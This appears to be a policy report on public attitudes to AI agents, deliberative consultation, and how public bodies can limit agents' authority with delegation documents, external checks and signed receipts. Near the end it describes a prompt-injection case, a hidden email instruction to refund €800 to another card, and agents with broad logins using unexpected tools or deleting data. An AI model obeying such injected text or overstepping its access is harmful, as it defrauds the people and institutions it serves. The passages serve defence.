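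Government and university surveys often have better samples but mostly ask about AI in general. DSIT (2026) wrote to random addresses and got usable answers from 30,698 British adults. It found that 97% were aware of AI and 59% had used generative AI in the past three months. The closest question to agents was about workplace AI that can make decisions and act on its own, which 19% said they had used. That seems high because few firms in DSIT's earlier business survey used agentic AI, although use has grown since and large employers account for many workers. The sample may also be skewed despite random selection, as only about one in five adults at the sampled addresses replied.

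Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The Australian National University's release *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026) reports that 48.6% of Australian adults have used generative AI at least once. A town can't learn from either figure what people would let an agent do. Someone can worry about AI taking jobs and still want an agent to renew their parking permit. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* avoids part of the problem by reporting a probability sample's views on specific uses, but its survey dates from November 2024, before most people could have tried an agent.

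### The gap between willingness and use

When Consumer Reports asked whether people had ever used a financial service in which AI acted for them without fixed rules, 1% said yes and 29% weren't sure. Most of the 1% described ordinary automation, such as overdraft protection. Actual use was therefore close to zero, even though about a third of respondents were comfortable with an agent moving their money to avoid fees.

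The FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey for Britain's financial regulator, measures willingness more carefully. In April 2026, the pollster Yonder showed each of 5,026 people from an online panel three versions of one financial service. When AI only made recommendations, 36% said they would definitely or probably use the service. That fell to 30% when the AI could act but had to ask permission each time, and to 20% when it acted alone within limits the customer had set.

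Far fewer have done anything similar. About 16% used AI for personal finance, and 14% of those had given it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. That is about 2% of everyone surveyed, a tenth of the share willing to use the most autonomous version. Some of the gap exists because few such services are available yet. But some of the willingness also seems tentative, since only 13% would give AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, which many of these services would need.

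Some of the public's willingness to use agents may depend on a mistake. Among regular AI users who trusted AI to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them, 51% were likely to use the autonomous version, compared with 21% of more sceptical regular users. The trusting group was also about twice as likely (39% to 18%) to think they could complain through a formal route if a general-purpose chatbot gave them bad investment advice, although no such route exists. If they learned this, some of them might change their minds about agents.

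### Global Dialogues and the wish to be asked first

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that collects public views on AI, has the broadest international evidence. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports on the sixth round of its Global Dialogues, an online survey and discussion with over 1,000 participants from around 70 countries. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if asking made the agents slower. Three-quarters thought automatic refunds for AI's financial mistakes were very important. Of those who used AI at work every day, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made an error.

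In the FCA survey, 56% said they wouldn't use the version of the agent that asked permission every time. People seem to want to approve an agent's actions if they must have one, but many would rather not have an agent.

Trust varied by region. About a third of participants in Asia trusted AI companies, and confidence in government was lower. Europeans leaned towards public institutions and regulation. Participants in Africa and the Middle East moderately trusted AI but strongly wanted human oversight. North Americans were optimistic about innovation but sceptical about accountability.

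These contrasts may be weaker than they sound. A thousand people across 70 countries averages about 14 per country, and a region with 200 participants would have a margin of error of about seven points. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* calls Asia's 31.9% trust in AI companies high, but the group's *How the World Lives with AI* puts the worldwide figure for the year at about 34%. The latter also found that 55% trusted AI chatbots, so trusting a product doesn't necessarily mean trusting the company behind it.

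Participants come from Prolific, a platform where people sign up for paid online studies. About half of them used AI every day, while DSIT's figures imply that only about a fifth of British adults do, so the sample probably understates how wary less experienced people are. The round also had partners with a commercial interest in agents, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, through a Stanford forum on the subject, though the results are hardly favourable to those companies.

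### Differences by age, task and reversibility

Older people are much less willing to use agents. In Australia, 38% of people under 30 would consider one, compared with 34% of those aged 30 to 55 and 12% of those over 55. In the FCA survey, willingness to use the autonomous version peaked at 30% among 25- to 34-year-olds and fell to 7% among those aged 75 and over. But the youngest adults aren't always the most willing. In SEON's poll, 47% of Gen Z were uncomfortable with an agent using their card, compared with 34% of Millennials. A town whose service is used mostly by elderly people should look at older respondents' answers rather than the average.

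The task matters about as much as age. A quarter of Australians would let an agent add items to a shopping list unchecked, and 17% would let it manage their calendar. Only 8% would let it book flights or holidays. This fits the idea that people delegate what they can easily undo, since cancelling a flight is often expensive. But flights also cost more than groceries, so the poll can't separate reversibility from price. Negotiating a lower bill came second at 19%, perhaps because it could save money.

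Personal meaning also affects what people will delegate. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of 289 American adults who had used AI, covered 45 uses in nine areas of life. Participants wanted less automation where they thought it would reduce their personal fulfilment, and more where they expected it to save money. One person Accenture interviewed would happily let an agent buy detergent or plane tickets but wanted to choose the hotel room themselves.

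The order of tasks can even reverse from one survey to another. Moving money between accounts was among the most acceptable of Consumer Reports' five actions, but the least popular of the FCA's five services. Consumer Reports mentioned avoiding fees and asked how comfortable people were, while the FCA asked whether they would use the service. The surveys also covered different countries, so a town shouldn't rely on a ranking of tasks from somewhere else.

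### Which safeguards change people's answers

Consumer Reports asked what would make people more comfortable with agents making financial decisions. The most popular safeguards were access to a human who could override the agent (47%), approving each action (45%), full reimbursement for mistakes (44%) and being able to undo any action easily (43%). SEON's poll found similar preferences, with 50% choosing human support and 42% choosing the ability to reverse mistakes. This agreement is reassuring because the two polls had very different samples and sponsors.

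Views on regulation depend more on the wording. Only 23% of Consumer Reports' respondents would be reassured to know that a government agency regulated the agent, the lowest share for any listed safeguard. In Britain, 32% of the FCA's respondents chose "clear rules protecting me if something went wrong", the most popular option. Americans may trust government less, but the British option also promises protection, which sounds better than a mention of an agency.

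About a quarter of people in all three surveys said that nothing on the list would persuade them. A public service that people can't avoid therefore needs to keep a route that doesn't involve an agent.

Ticking a safeguard on a list takes little effort, and people may not know what would change their minds. The FCA's three versions come closer to measuring a safeguard's effect. Willingness was 20% without a permission step and 30% with one. But everyone saw the versions in order of increasing autonomy, which may have encouraged them to give a lower answer each time. A better design would show each person only one version, chosen at random.

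### Three model questions

Before using any question, a town should try it on a few people and ask what they thought it meant. Gallup did this with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain before settling its questions about AI. The questions below avoid the word "agent" because people understand it in very different ways.

1. **Awareness.** "Some software can do things for you as well as answer questions. For example, it can compare energy tariffs and switch you to a cheaper one. Before today, had you heard of software like this?" The options are "yes, and I could explain it to a friend", "yes, but only the name or the general idea", "no" and "not sure". This measures whether people recognise what agents do, which a question about having heard of AI can't show.

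2. **Use.** "In the past three months, has any AI software sent a message, made a booking, paid for something or changed an account for you? Please don't count standing orders or anything else that follows a fixed schedule." Anyone who says yes then describes what it did and whether they approved that action first. This measures actual use, and the descriptions let researchers remove chatbots and ordinary automation from the count.

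3. **Willingness.** "Suppose the council offered AI software that renews your parking permit each year for up to €80. It would [ask you before paying / pay and then tell you]. If it made a mistake, you [could / could not] cancel within 14 days and get your money back. If this were available today, would you use it, renew online yourself, renew with a member of staff, or are you not sure?" Each person sees one of the four versions at random. Comparing the groups measures how much an approval gate and a right to cancel each change people's stated choice. With 2,000 respondents, a difference of more than about four points is unlikely to be chance. If the town later launches the service, it can compare these answers with the number of residents who sign up.

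## Involving the public in decisions about agents

A resident needs about a minute to answer the question about parking permits and say whether they would use the service. A harder question, such as whether an agent may refuse a benefit claim, takes longer because people first need to know how often officials wrongly refuse claims now, how often the agent would, and how long an appeal takes. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that polls indicate only broadly how the public might judge different proposals for regulating AI.

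Other methods give a smaller group of people information and time to discuss it. They differ in how demanding they are for participants and in what they produce.

| What the authority wants to know | Method | Time per participant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people think now | Survey | Minutes | Percentages |
| What people would think if they knew more | Deliberative poll | A few hours to a few days | Percentages before and after |
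| Why people object, and to which uses | Public dialogue | Several days, part-time | Reasons and conditions |
| What policy an informed group would write | Citizens' assembly | Several weekends | Recommendations |

If officials have two or three workable options, a deliberative poll can show which one people prefer once they are informed. South Korea held such a poll in 2017 on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, a case that *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) revisits. If officials don't yet know what residents object to, a dialogue should come first, because a poll would test only the options officials had thought of. An assembly suits a broad question, provided the authority is willing to receive dozens of recommendations it didn't write.

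### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed deliberative polling. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), its aim is to reveal what a representative group would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it more deeply. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe the procedure in detail:

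1. The organisers select participants at random, as far as they can. In-person polls typically have 200 to 300.
2. Everyone answers a first survey.
3. Everyone receives a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
4. Participants discuss the proposals in groups of about 8 to 15. Moderators encourage everyone to talk, but they may not give opinions, add information, correct false statements or push for agreement.
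5. The groups put questions to a panel of experts.
6. Everyone answers the survey again.
7. The organisers typically compare the change in participants' opinions with the change in a control group that didn't deliberate.

The control group matters because opinions can change for reasons unrelated to the discussion. Suppose support for letting an agent refuse claims rises from 30% to 42% among participants, and from 30% to 35% in the control group because of something in the news. Deliberation then accounts for about 7 of the 12 points.

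The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll of this kind about a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions. The lab, which Fishkin directs, compared 202 participants from across the United States with a control group of 273, and 52 from Colorado with a control group of 67. These comparisons may be skewed, because people who turn up to deliberate may differ from people who only fill in surveys. Gelauff and colleagues mention a study that avoided this problem by having two groups deliberate on different subjects, so that each could serve as the control for the other.

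The rule against correcting false statements stops moderators from steering the group. But it leaves error correction to the briefing and the experts, so participants may still believe a false claim at the last survey if nobody raises it with the experts.

Most recent polls take place online, on a Stanford platform that uses software instead of a moderator. The software queues speakers, cuts off monologues and privately prompts quiet people to speak. Gelauff and colleagues, who built the platform, cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person, to meet by video with a human moderator, or to use the platform. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. Online polls save the cost of travel and venues, but participants miss the conversations over coffee, and people without a quiet room or much confidence with computers may stay away.

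Participants in deliberative polls often learn about the subject and change their minds, and they can become less polarised on complex policy questions. Much of this evidence comes from Fishkin and colleagues, who have an obvious stake in the method. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024), which Fishkin also co-wrote, has the most relevant result for a public body. In this study, which had a control group, participants considered AI in decisions about where to settle refugees, a welfare-to-work programme and parole. They became more supportive overall as they learned about these uses. As with the tools that Nesta assessed, though, this support isn't permission for AI to decide alone.

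### Stanford's Industry-Wide Forum

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, in which 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about how companies should develop and deploy agents. The companies involved were Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier tasks if agents came with privacy protections or user controls, such as requiring approval before the agent finalises an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture, but wanted agents to ask the user about it rather than guess from location or language. The wish to approve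 risky actions matches the Global Dialogues results.

How far opinions moved is less clear. The lab's announcement and Meta's summary describe the results only in words, so "more open" could mean a shift of five points or thirty, and most participants might still object to an agent that manages their medicines. Neither mentions a control group. Anyone who wants to rely on the forum should check the lab's separate results report for the percentages before and after deliberation.

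Neither account names a product that a company changed because of the forum. Cohere's chief AI officer said the participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests Cohere took them as support for what it was already doing. Companies may have changed settings without announcing it, but then the participants can't know whether they had any influence.

The discussions were also short. Gelauff and colleagues list two sessions with 2.5 hours of scheduled group discussion. The 535 people assigned to a group spent 903 hours in the discussions, an average of about an hour and 40 minutes each. The results include only 503 people, probably because such reports leave out anyone who didn't complete both surveys.

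Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, announced a second forum for later in 2026, with more companies. As of early December, the lab does not appear to have published any results from that forum. A seminar notice in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Information Technology* pages refers to a completed "2026" forum but links to the announcement about November 2025.

### Snohomish County and Cambridgeshire

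Two local exercises gave people much more time, although both were about AI in general. In Snohomish County, in Washington state, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends to consider how their local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus. They spent over 1,000 hours in total, or at least 25 hours each, about 15 times as long as the average participant spent in Stanford's group discussions.

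*Public dialogue on AI in local government*, from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, gives interim results from a dialogue the programme commissioned in Cambridgeshire, England. In November 2025, 95 residents spent five days in an online forum, where they kept a diary of their dealings with local services and commented on five fictional case studies. Twenty-nine of the residents then attended a workshop.

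| | Stanford forum | Snohomish County | Cambridgeshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 503 | 40 | 95, of whom 29 also met in person |
| Subject | AI agents | AI in county government | AI in local government |
| Who began it | Stanford and technology companies | The county | A university |
| Main result | Attitudes before and after | 35 recommendations | Hopes, conditions and red lines |

The Cambridgeshire dialogue is the most useful of the three for a town that has to decide what an agent may do, because participants explained which decisions they would let AI make. Many began by saying that AI should never make a final decision. After further discussion, some groups narrowed this to decisions about people or things that directly affect their lives. They could imagine AI grading a pothole and sending out a repair team, but not deciding an appeal against a school exclusion. Some would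 keep AI out of benefits, housing and social services altogether. They also wanted a named person to be responsible for every use of AI.

A dialogue can't show how common these views are, as the interim report mostly refers to "many" or "some" participants. The Snohomish recommendations had to win approval, so they are easier for a government to act on. However, New America's announcement doesn't include the county's response, and a committee could easily note all 35 recommendations without acting on them.

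### Criticisms of company-sponsored deliberation

Stanford's forum is one of several that technology companies have paid for or helped to organise. Malkin and Alnemr examine deliberative projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Critics usually complain that companies choose the questions, nobody has to follow the answers, samples are small and the briefing shapes what participants think.

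The complaint about questions has some support. According to Meta, the forum's guiding questions are how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both presuppose that companies will build agents. In its launch announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future*, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab said that the forum would improve "product market fit" and help build trust and legitimacy with users. A company with those aims has little reason to ask whether it should withdraw a product.

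*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a framework based on transparency, accountability and trustworthiness, and describes the Stanford forums as discussions of those three principles. A consortium that includes Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and Stanford is writing industry guidelines based on the same principles. Participants may be able to influence how the companies apply the framework, but they had little chance to object to the framework itself.

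The organisers answer that the forum dealt with difficult trade-offs that companies face. That is a fair reason to let companies suggest questions, since discussing decisions nobody is about to make would waste participants' time. But it doesn't explain why participants couldn't add their own.

The organisers promised to publish the findings, and Cheng and colleagues say the findings will guide both technical and policy frameworks. Publication helps outsiders hold companies to account only if the companies also publish what they did about each finding. A table with a row for each finding and a column for each company would be enough, and it would take almost no work to produce.

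The sample size is a less serious limitation than who could take part. If the 503 participants were split about evenly between the two countries, each country's percentages would have a margin of error of roughly six points, which is small enough to tell a clear majority from a minority. The lab describes both national samples as representative, but the sessions were online and in English or Hindi, which excluded the many Indians who speak neither. Combined results can also hide differences between countries. In a related forum on AI wearables such as smart glasses, Americans favoured individual choice in public places, while Indians slightly preferred government rules, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*.

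The lab had academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, check the briefing for balance. The Collective Intelligence Project also advised the forum, so it wasn't fully independent. Universities also find it difficult to keep briefings independent. In Cambridgeshire, the director and chair of ai@cam, which promotes AI innovation, introduced participants to the subject.

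Critics have some reason to worry about briefings, because people often leave these events more favourable to AI. This happened in the public-sector poll by Arnesen and colleagues and in a four-country forum on chatbots that Meta held with Stanford (described in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*). Participants may have lost some unfounded fears, or the briefings may have explained the benefits more vividly than the harms. Organisers could find out by giving half of the groups, chosen at random, a briefing written by critics of AI. If both halves ended up with similar views, the complaint would be much weaker.

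### Assemblies with real power

Some people want to take these exercises out of companies' hands. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang propose a global citizens' assembly that is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They argue that companies and countries would slow down the development of the most powerful models if they could trust their rivals to do the same. That trust requires a way to verify what rivals are doing and a witness that everyone believes. Evaluators can do the checking, but if companies hire them and define the risk thresholds, their findings won't reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. An assembly that represents humanity's diversity might be a witness that both would believe.

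The assembly's only power would be its credibility, but Washington might doubt that Chinese members could speak freely, and Beijing might doubt an assembly with organisers based abroad. The proposal also wouldn't settle what a benefits agent may do, because it is about how fast AI should advance.

The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on the subject, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Connected by Data, the campaign's interim secretariat, set out several forms that public involvement could take in its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), from sending public delegates to summits to a transnational assembly with members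 chosen by lot. Most of these would let people express their views without giving them the power to decide. A local assembly could have more power than a global one, because a council can promise in advance to adopt the assembly's recommendations.

Assemblies may be too slow for some decisions about agents. Weekly use of Codex grew more than fivefold in five months, and an authority could spend that long recruiting an assembly and waiting for its report. It therefore has good reason not to ask citizens which model to buy. The delay matters less if the question is whether a person must approve every refusal of a benefit, since the answer is unlikely to change with the next model.

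AI might also speed up deliberation. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tested agents that deliberate on people's behalf with 746 participants. Most preferred to take part themselves, though they rated the agents fairer than giving their views to a single AI model. Agents had more influence when their instructions made them wordier or less cooperative, so people who are good at writing prompts could gain an advantage. Replacing people entirely looks worse. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* built 498 agents from the survey records of the South Korean nuclear poll, and they reproduced neither the real panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

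The other objection is that ordinary people lack the expertise to test whether an agent's safeguards work, and a weekend of briefings won't change that. But experts have no special authority on how many wrong refusals are acceptable in return for faster decisions. It would be sensible for specialists to measure the error rates and for citizens to decide which ones they would accept. This works less well for Landemore's assembly, because whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace is largely a technical question.

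### Consulting on one decision

Suppose a national benefits agency wants to use an agent to handle claims for housing support. All the figures here are invented. In a test on old claims, officials took five weeks and wrongly refused 4 in every 100 eligible people. The agent took a day and wrongly refused 6. The agency has to decide whether the agent may refuse claims, and its lawyers have removed any option that the law forbids. Four remain:

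- **A.** The agent prepares the file, and an official decides every claim.
- **B.** The agent may approve claims, but only an official may refuse one.
- **C.** The agent may also refuse a claim when a fixed rule settles it, such as an income limit. An official reviews the refusal if the claimant asks.
- **D.** The agent may refuse any claim, and the claimant can appeal.

A deliberative poll suits this decision because the options are clear. An independent body, such as the national audit office, should run it so that the agency doesn't choose who judges it.

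The audit office invites 10,000 people at random, 2,500 of them from the agency's records of recent claimants. If one in twenty volunteers, the office has about 500 people and randomly selects 200 participants and a control group of 200 from them. A quarter of each group are recent claimants, because an ordinary sample might include only a handful. The office weights the overall result to match the population and publishes the claimants' answers separately. With groups of this size, a difference between them of less than about ten percentage points could easily be due to chance. Participants meet in person for a weekend because some claimants won't have a quiet room or a reliable connection at home. They receive pay, travel and childcare.

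A claimants' organisation and the agency each write half of the briefing that participants read, and both must agree on the figures. Half of the groups read that the agent wrongly refuses 6 in 100 eligible people, and the other half read that it correctly approves 94 in 100. If the two sets of groups vote very differently, the agency should treat the result with caution.

**What they decide.** On the first day, participants can add a fifth option. At the end, each person votes privately on the options and answers two questions: how many wrong refusals per 100 eligible claims should be enough to suspend the agent's power to refuse, and how quickly an official must review a disputed refusal.

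**What the agency must answer.** Before the invitations go out, the head of the agency publishes these commitments:

1. Within 60 days of the vote, the agency will adopt the option that won a majority or explain to parliament why it hasn't. If no option wins a majority, it will explain its choice in the same way.
2. Its explanation will address the participants' reasons and include any new evidence it relies on.
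3. It will publish the results of both surveys, including those of the control group.
4. Every three months it will publish how many claims the agent refused, how many of those refusals officials reversed, and the error rate in a random sample that officials have checked.
5. It will consult again before it gives the agent wider authority.

If 58% of participants vote for option B and the agency chooses C because it is cheaper, the minister has to defend that choice in parliament with the vote on the record. If the agency adopts C and the participants set the limit at 5 wrong refusals in 100, the agent can't start refusing claims until its error rate falls from 6 to 5 in 100.

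## Choosing tasks for agents and limiting their authority

An institution can use a deliberative poll to settle whether an agent may refuse housing claims, but it can't consult the public about each of its hundreds of smaller tasks, so staff need a procedure they can apply themselves. They can first screen out tasks where mistakes would be hard to find, undo or contain. For the remaining tasks, they can compare the saving with the expected loss, then write down exactly what the agent may do.

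### Screening tasks

For each task, staff should establish how someone would check the result, how long a mistake stays reversible, and how much anyone could lose before somebody noticed. The answers for a town might look like this:

| Task | Checking the result | Undoing a mistake | Possible loss before someone notices | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort incoming post | The clerk who receives it sees the error | Forward the letter | A few days' delay | Act alone |
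| Approve small café seating areas | Compare with the by-law and the map | Easy until the owner buys tables | A few thousand euros | Act, while a clerk checks a sample |
| Refund a permit fee | Match the bank record to the register | Hard once the money has gone | The amount times the number of refunds | Act within a cap |
| Refuse a housing claim | Takes nearly as long as deciding it again | An appeal takes weeks | Someone's home | Prepare the file |
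| Order a demolition | Needs a site visit | Impossible afterwards | A building | Collect documents |

Mistakes often become irreversible sooner than people expect. A town can withdraw a faulty permit the next morning, but if a café owner has already bought tables because of it, the town can only offer compensation.

The possible loss depends on how many times the agent acts before someone stops it. In Eastmoor's drill, the faulty agent's €80 refunds would have added up to €7,600. If the bank had allowed only ten refunds a day, the loss would have stopped at €800. A task that fails the screen can therefore pass once the agent has less authority.

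The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) considers where governments should start using agents. It assesses types of government activity, whichever department carries them out, by the public value an agent could add and the complexity of the work. It favours starting where the value is high and the complexity manageable. It warns that governments that invest in the wrong places will launch pilots that never expand and will undermine confidence in the technology.

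This is a sensible way to draw up a shortlist, but each task on it still needs screening, because a valuable and fairly simple activity can include an irreversible step. Licensing street traders, for example, is mostly routine, but it also includes revoking licences.

Organisations that already use agents seem to choose tasks in a similar way. The OECD interviewed practitioners in 25 organisations in 11 countries, including AI developers, companies, public bodies and academic institutions. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. They mostly used agents for structured tasks where they could check the outcome and where errors were reversible or had limited consequences. Many also set checkpoints, a form of approval gate.

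The finding about autonomy is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that can do almost anything still counts as restricted if it can't open one database. Organisations that agree to an OECD interview may also be more careful than most. EY's much larger survey found that agents could make or approve important business decisions at many organisations.

### Comparing the saving with the expected loss

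Suppose the permit agent saves 28 minutes per application, as in the earlier example. At €30 an hour, that is €14 of staff time. Suppose also that one letter in 1,000 contains an error that the clerk's review misses. Leaving aside the price of the software, delegation pays as long as

q × L < s

Here s is the saving per task, q is the share of results with an unnoticed error, and L is the average cost of an unnoticed error. With these numbers, delegation saves money only if L is below €14,000 (€14 ÷ 0.001). The net time saving already accounts for redoing the bad letters that the clerk catches, so q counts only those the clerk misses.

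Clerks also make errors, and a fair comparison subtracts these from the agent's. If a clerk working by hand sends one faulty letter in 2,000, and those errors cost as much as the agent's, the agent adds only one error per 2,000 letters. The break-even cost then rises to €28,000.

The office probably doesn't know q. By Lijo's rule of thumb, it takes about 3,000 faultless results in a row to show a fault rate below one in 1,000, which would take seven and a half years at 400 applications a year. After one faultless year, the office could say only that the rate is probably below one in 133, which lowers the break-even cost to about €1,900. For a small office, limiting L will usually be easier than measuring q.

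**Rare errors.** Suppose one approval in 100,000 puts tables across a fire exit and leads to a claim of €2 million. That adds an average of €20 to the cost of each application, which is more than the agent saves. But at 400 applications a year, such an error would happen about once in 250 years, so a trial would almost certainly show a saving. Staff have to think of these cases themselves and can then exclude them from the agent's authority, for example by sending every application near a fire exit to a clerk.

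**Correlated errors.** If one letter in 1,000 is wrong and the errors are independent, the town sends a bad letter about every two and a half years. But a repealed by-law could make all 33 letters in a month wrong. If that happened once in 83 years, the average error rate would be the same, but 33 café owners would get bad letters in the same month. Past checks are also less reassuring about this kind of error, because 3,000 correct letters under the old by-law don't show whether letters under the new one will be correct. Other towns may use the same agent, or another built on the same model, so many of them could have the same fault in the same week.

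**Errors that fall on other people.** The town keeps the €14, but the café owner may bear the loss from an error. If the owner wastes €3,000 on tables and the town pays nothing, the town's accounts show only savings. The calculation should include everyone's losses, even those of people who never complain. Even then, 1,000 savings of €14 would cancel out one family's loss of €14,000 in housing support. Whether that is acceptable can't be decided by arithmetic, which is one reason to consult the people affected.

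For these reasons, the calculation is more reliable for rejecting tasks than for approving them. If a task would lose money even under optimistic assumptions, the office can drop it. If the calculation shows a small gain, the office should reduce the possible loss before relying on that result.

### Writing the authority down

An agent's authority should be set out in a document that a manager signs and that the bank, the permit register and the email system can enforce. It should also specify whether the agent may pass work to another agent. For example, if a café owner withdraws application 317 and is due a refund of the €80 fee, Eastmoor's permit agent handles the withdrawal but leaves the refund to a payments agent.

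| | From the town to the permit agent | From the permit agent to the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The permit agent's own account | The payments agent's own account |
| Principal | Town of Eastmoor | Town of Eastmoor |
| Responsible person | Head of permits | Head of permits |
| Permitted actions | Approve seating up to 20 square metres, refund fees | Refund the fee for application 317 to the card that paid it |
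| Amount | €80 per refund, €800 a day | €80 |
| Expiry | 30 September | Ten minutes after issue |
| Further delegation | Refunds only, to one other agent at a time | None |

The payments agent takes instructions from the permit agent but acts for the town. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the principal, for whom an agent acts, from whoever assigns it a subtask, because the two may differ in a chain of agents. The paper also distinguishes the power to withdraw an agent's authority from the power to shut it down. When a supplier runs a customer's agent, the customer may have only the first power. Eastmoor's staff learned this in the town's drill, when they had to call the supplier, so the town's document should also name whoever can switch the agent off.

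Some permissions should come with a duty. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that may install software but must then notify the head of security. Eastmoor could require its payments agent to enter every refund in the register within a minute, and have the bank block further refunds until the agent has done so.

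### How authority shrinks along the chain

The payments agent may do only what both columns of the table allow, so the lower amount and the earlier expiry apply, and it can take only actions that the permit agent could have taken itself. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, call this narrowing *attenuation*. Attenuation should also apply to withdrawal. If the head of permits cancels the permit agent's authority, the payments agent should immediately lose its authority over application 317, even if some of the ten minutes remain.

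Suppose the café owner's email contains a hidden instruction to refund €800 to a different card. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because a language model may treat text it reads as a command. Both agents might follow the instruction. But when the request reaches the bank, ordinary software checks it against what the payments agent is authorized to do and refuses it, because neither the amount nor the card is authorized.

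The check works because it runs outside the language models. Joshi and colleagues describe several industry frameworks and products that do this. They also cite joint advice from American and allied cybersecurity agencies to check every action rather than checking permissions once when the agent starts.

Narrowing the authority at each step does not limit the total. If the permit agent issued 100 authorities of €80 each, each would look valid, but together they would allow €8,000 in refunds. The bank therefore has to keep a running total for the whole chain and refuse any refund that would exceed the town's daily limit of €800.

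### Why ordinary logins fall short

The quickest way to set up an agent is often to give it a clerk's username and password. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that the agent can then impersonate the clerk, so the records can't show which of them acted. The agent also gets all the permissions of the clerk's role, though it may need only a few of them. It tries different routes to its goal, so it may use data or tools that nobody expected it to use, and in the worst case could delete a whole dataset.

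Giving the agent a permanent access key instead of a password is also risky, because anyone who obtains the key can use it and people often leave keys in configuration files and logs. Even an agent with narrow permissions may find a forgotten key and gain wider access. An office should therefore clean up old accounts before it introduces agents. It could also have a person approve each new request for access, but people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" out of habit.

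OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets you give an app limited access to your data without revealing your password. If you approve an on-screen request to let an app see your calendar, for example, the app gets a token, a digital pass that allows certain kinds of access.

Ibrahim and Li argue that OAuth suits apps with fixed needs but handles chains of agents badly. If a coding agent passes part of a developer's job to an agent that manages support tickets, the system needs several nested tokens. Each token's contents stay the same after it is issued, even if circumstances change or an agent needs to do something nobody listed.

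NIST's specialists are more optimistic about existing standards. They accept that the standards need to develop, but point out that organisations can already issue short-lived tokens for one narrow purpose. Such tokens are probably enough for Eastmoor, which runs both agents and knows what each one does. Ibrahim and Li's objection is stronger when agents from different organisations find each other while they work, because nobody can list the necessary permissions in advance.

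### What a receipt records

When the café owner asks who approved the refund, the town needs a record that links the payment to a person's decision. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a signed receipt for every action. For application 317, it would contain:

- the action, with the amount, the recipient's card and the time
- the authority behind it and the exact version of each rule that applied
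- what each check concluded
- the outcome
- digital signatures from the agent and from the software that checked it

An auditor could later run the same rules on the same request and see whether the result matched, as long as the town keeps old versions of its rules. Joshi and colleagues' prototype records a digital fingerprint of the rules in force when each decision was made. It also logs the names of data fields without their contents, so the log holds less personal information.

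A valid receipt shows that an action satisfied the rules, but the action may still have been a mistake. Kaul and colleagues give the example of a refund that was below the agent's limit but should have needed a manager's approval or the customer's consent. Their system therefore also checks rules written by the agent's owner and by the service where the agent acts, and applies the strictest verdict. A manager's approval can satisfy a requirement for review, but it can't extend the agent's authority. Kaul and colleagues leave prompt injection out of scope.

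The trade site Enterprise Security Tech reports a warning from official security guidance that a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments and still appear legitimate in audit logs. The town should therefore keep receipts where agents can't alter them and compare them with the bank statement each month. A payment without a receipt means something bypassed the checks. The log should also include refused requests, because a sudden run of them may be the first sign of an attack or a faulty agent.

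### What NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative has produced

NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with the stated aims of building public trust in agents and helping them work with each other and with other systems. The initiative supports industry-led standards, shared protocols, and research on agent identity and security. So far, NIST has produced questions, advice and drafts on agents, but no finished standard for agent identity.

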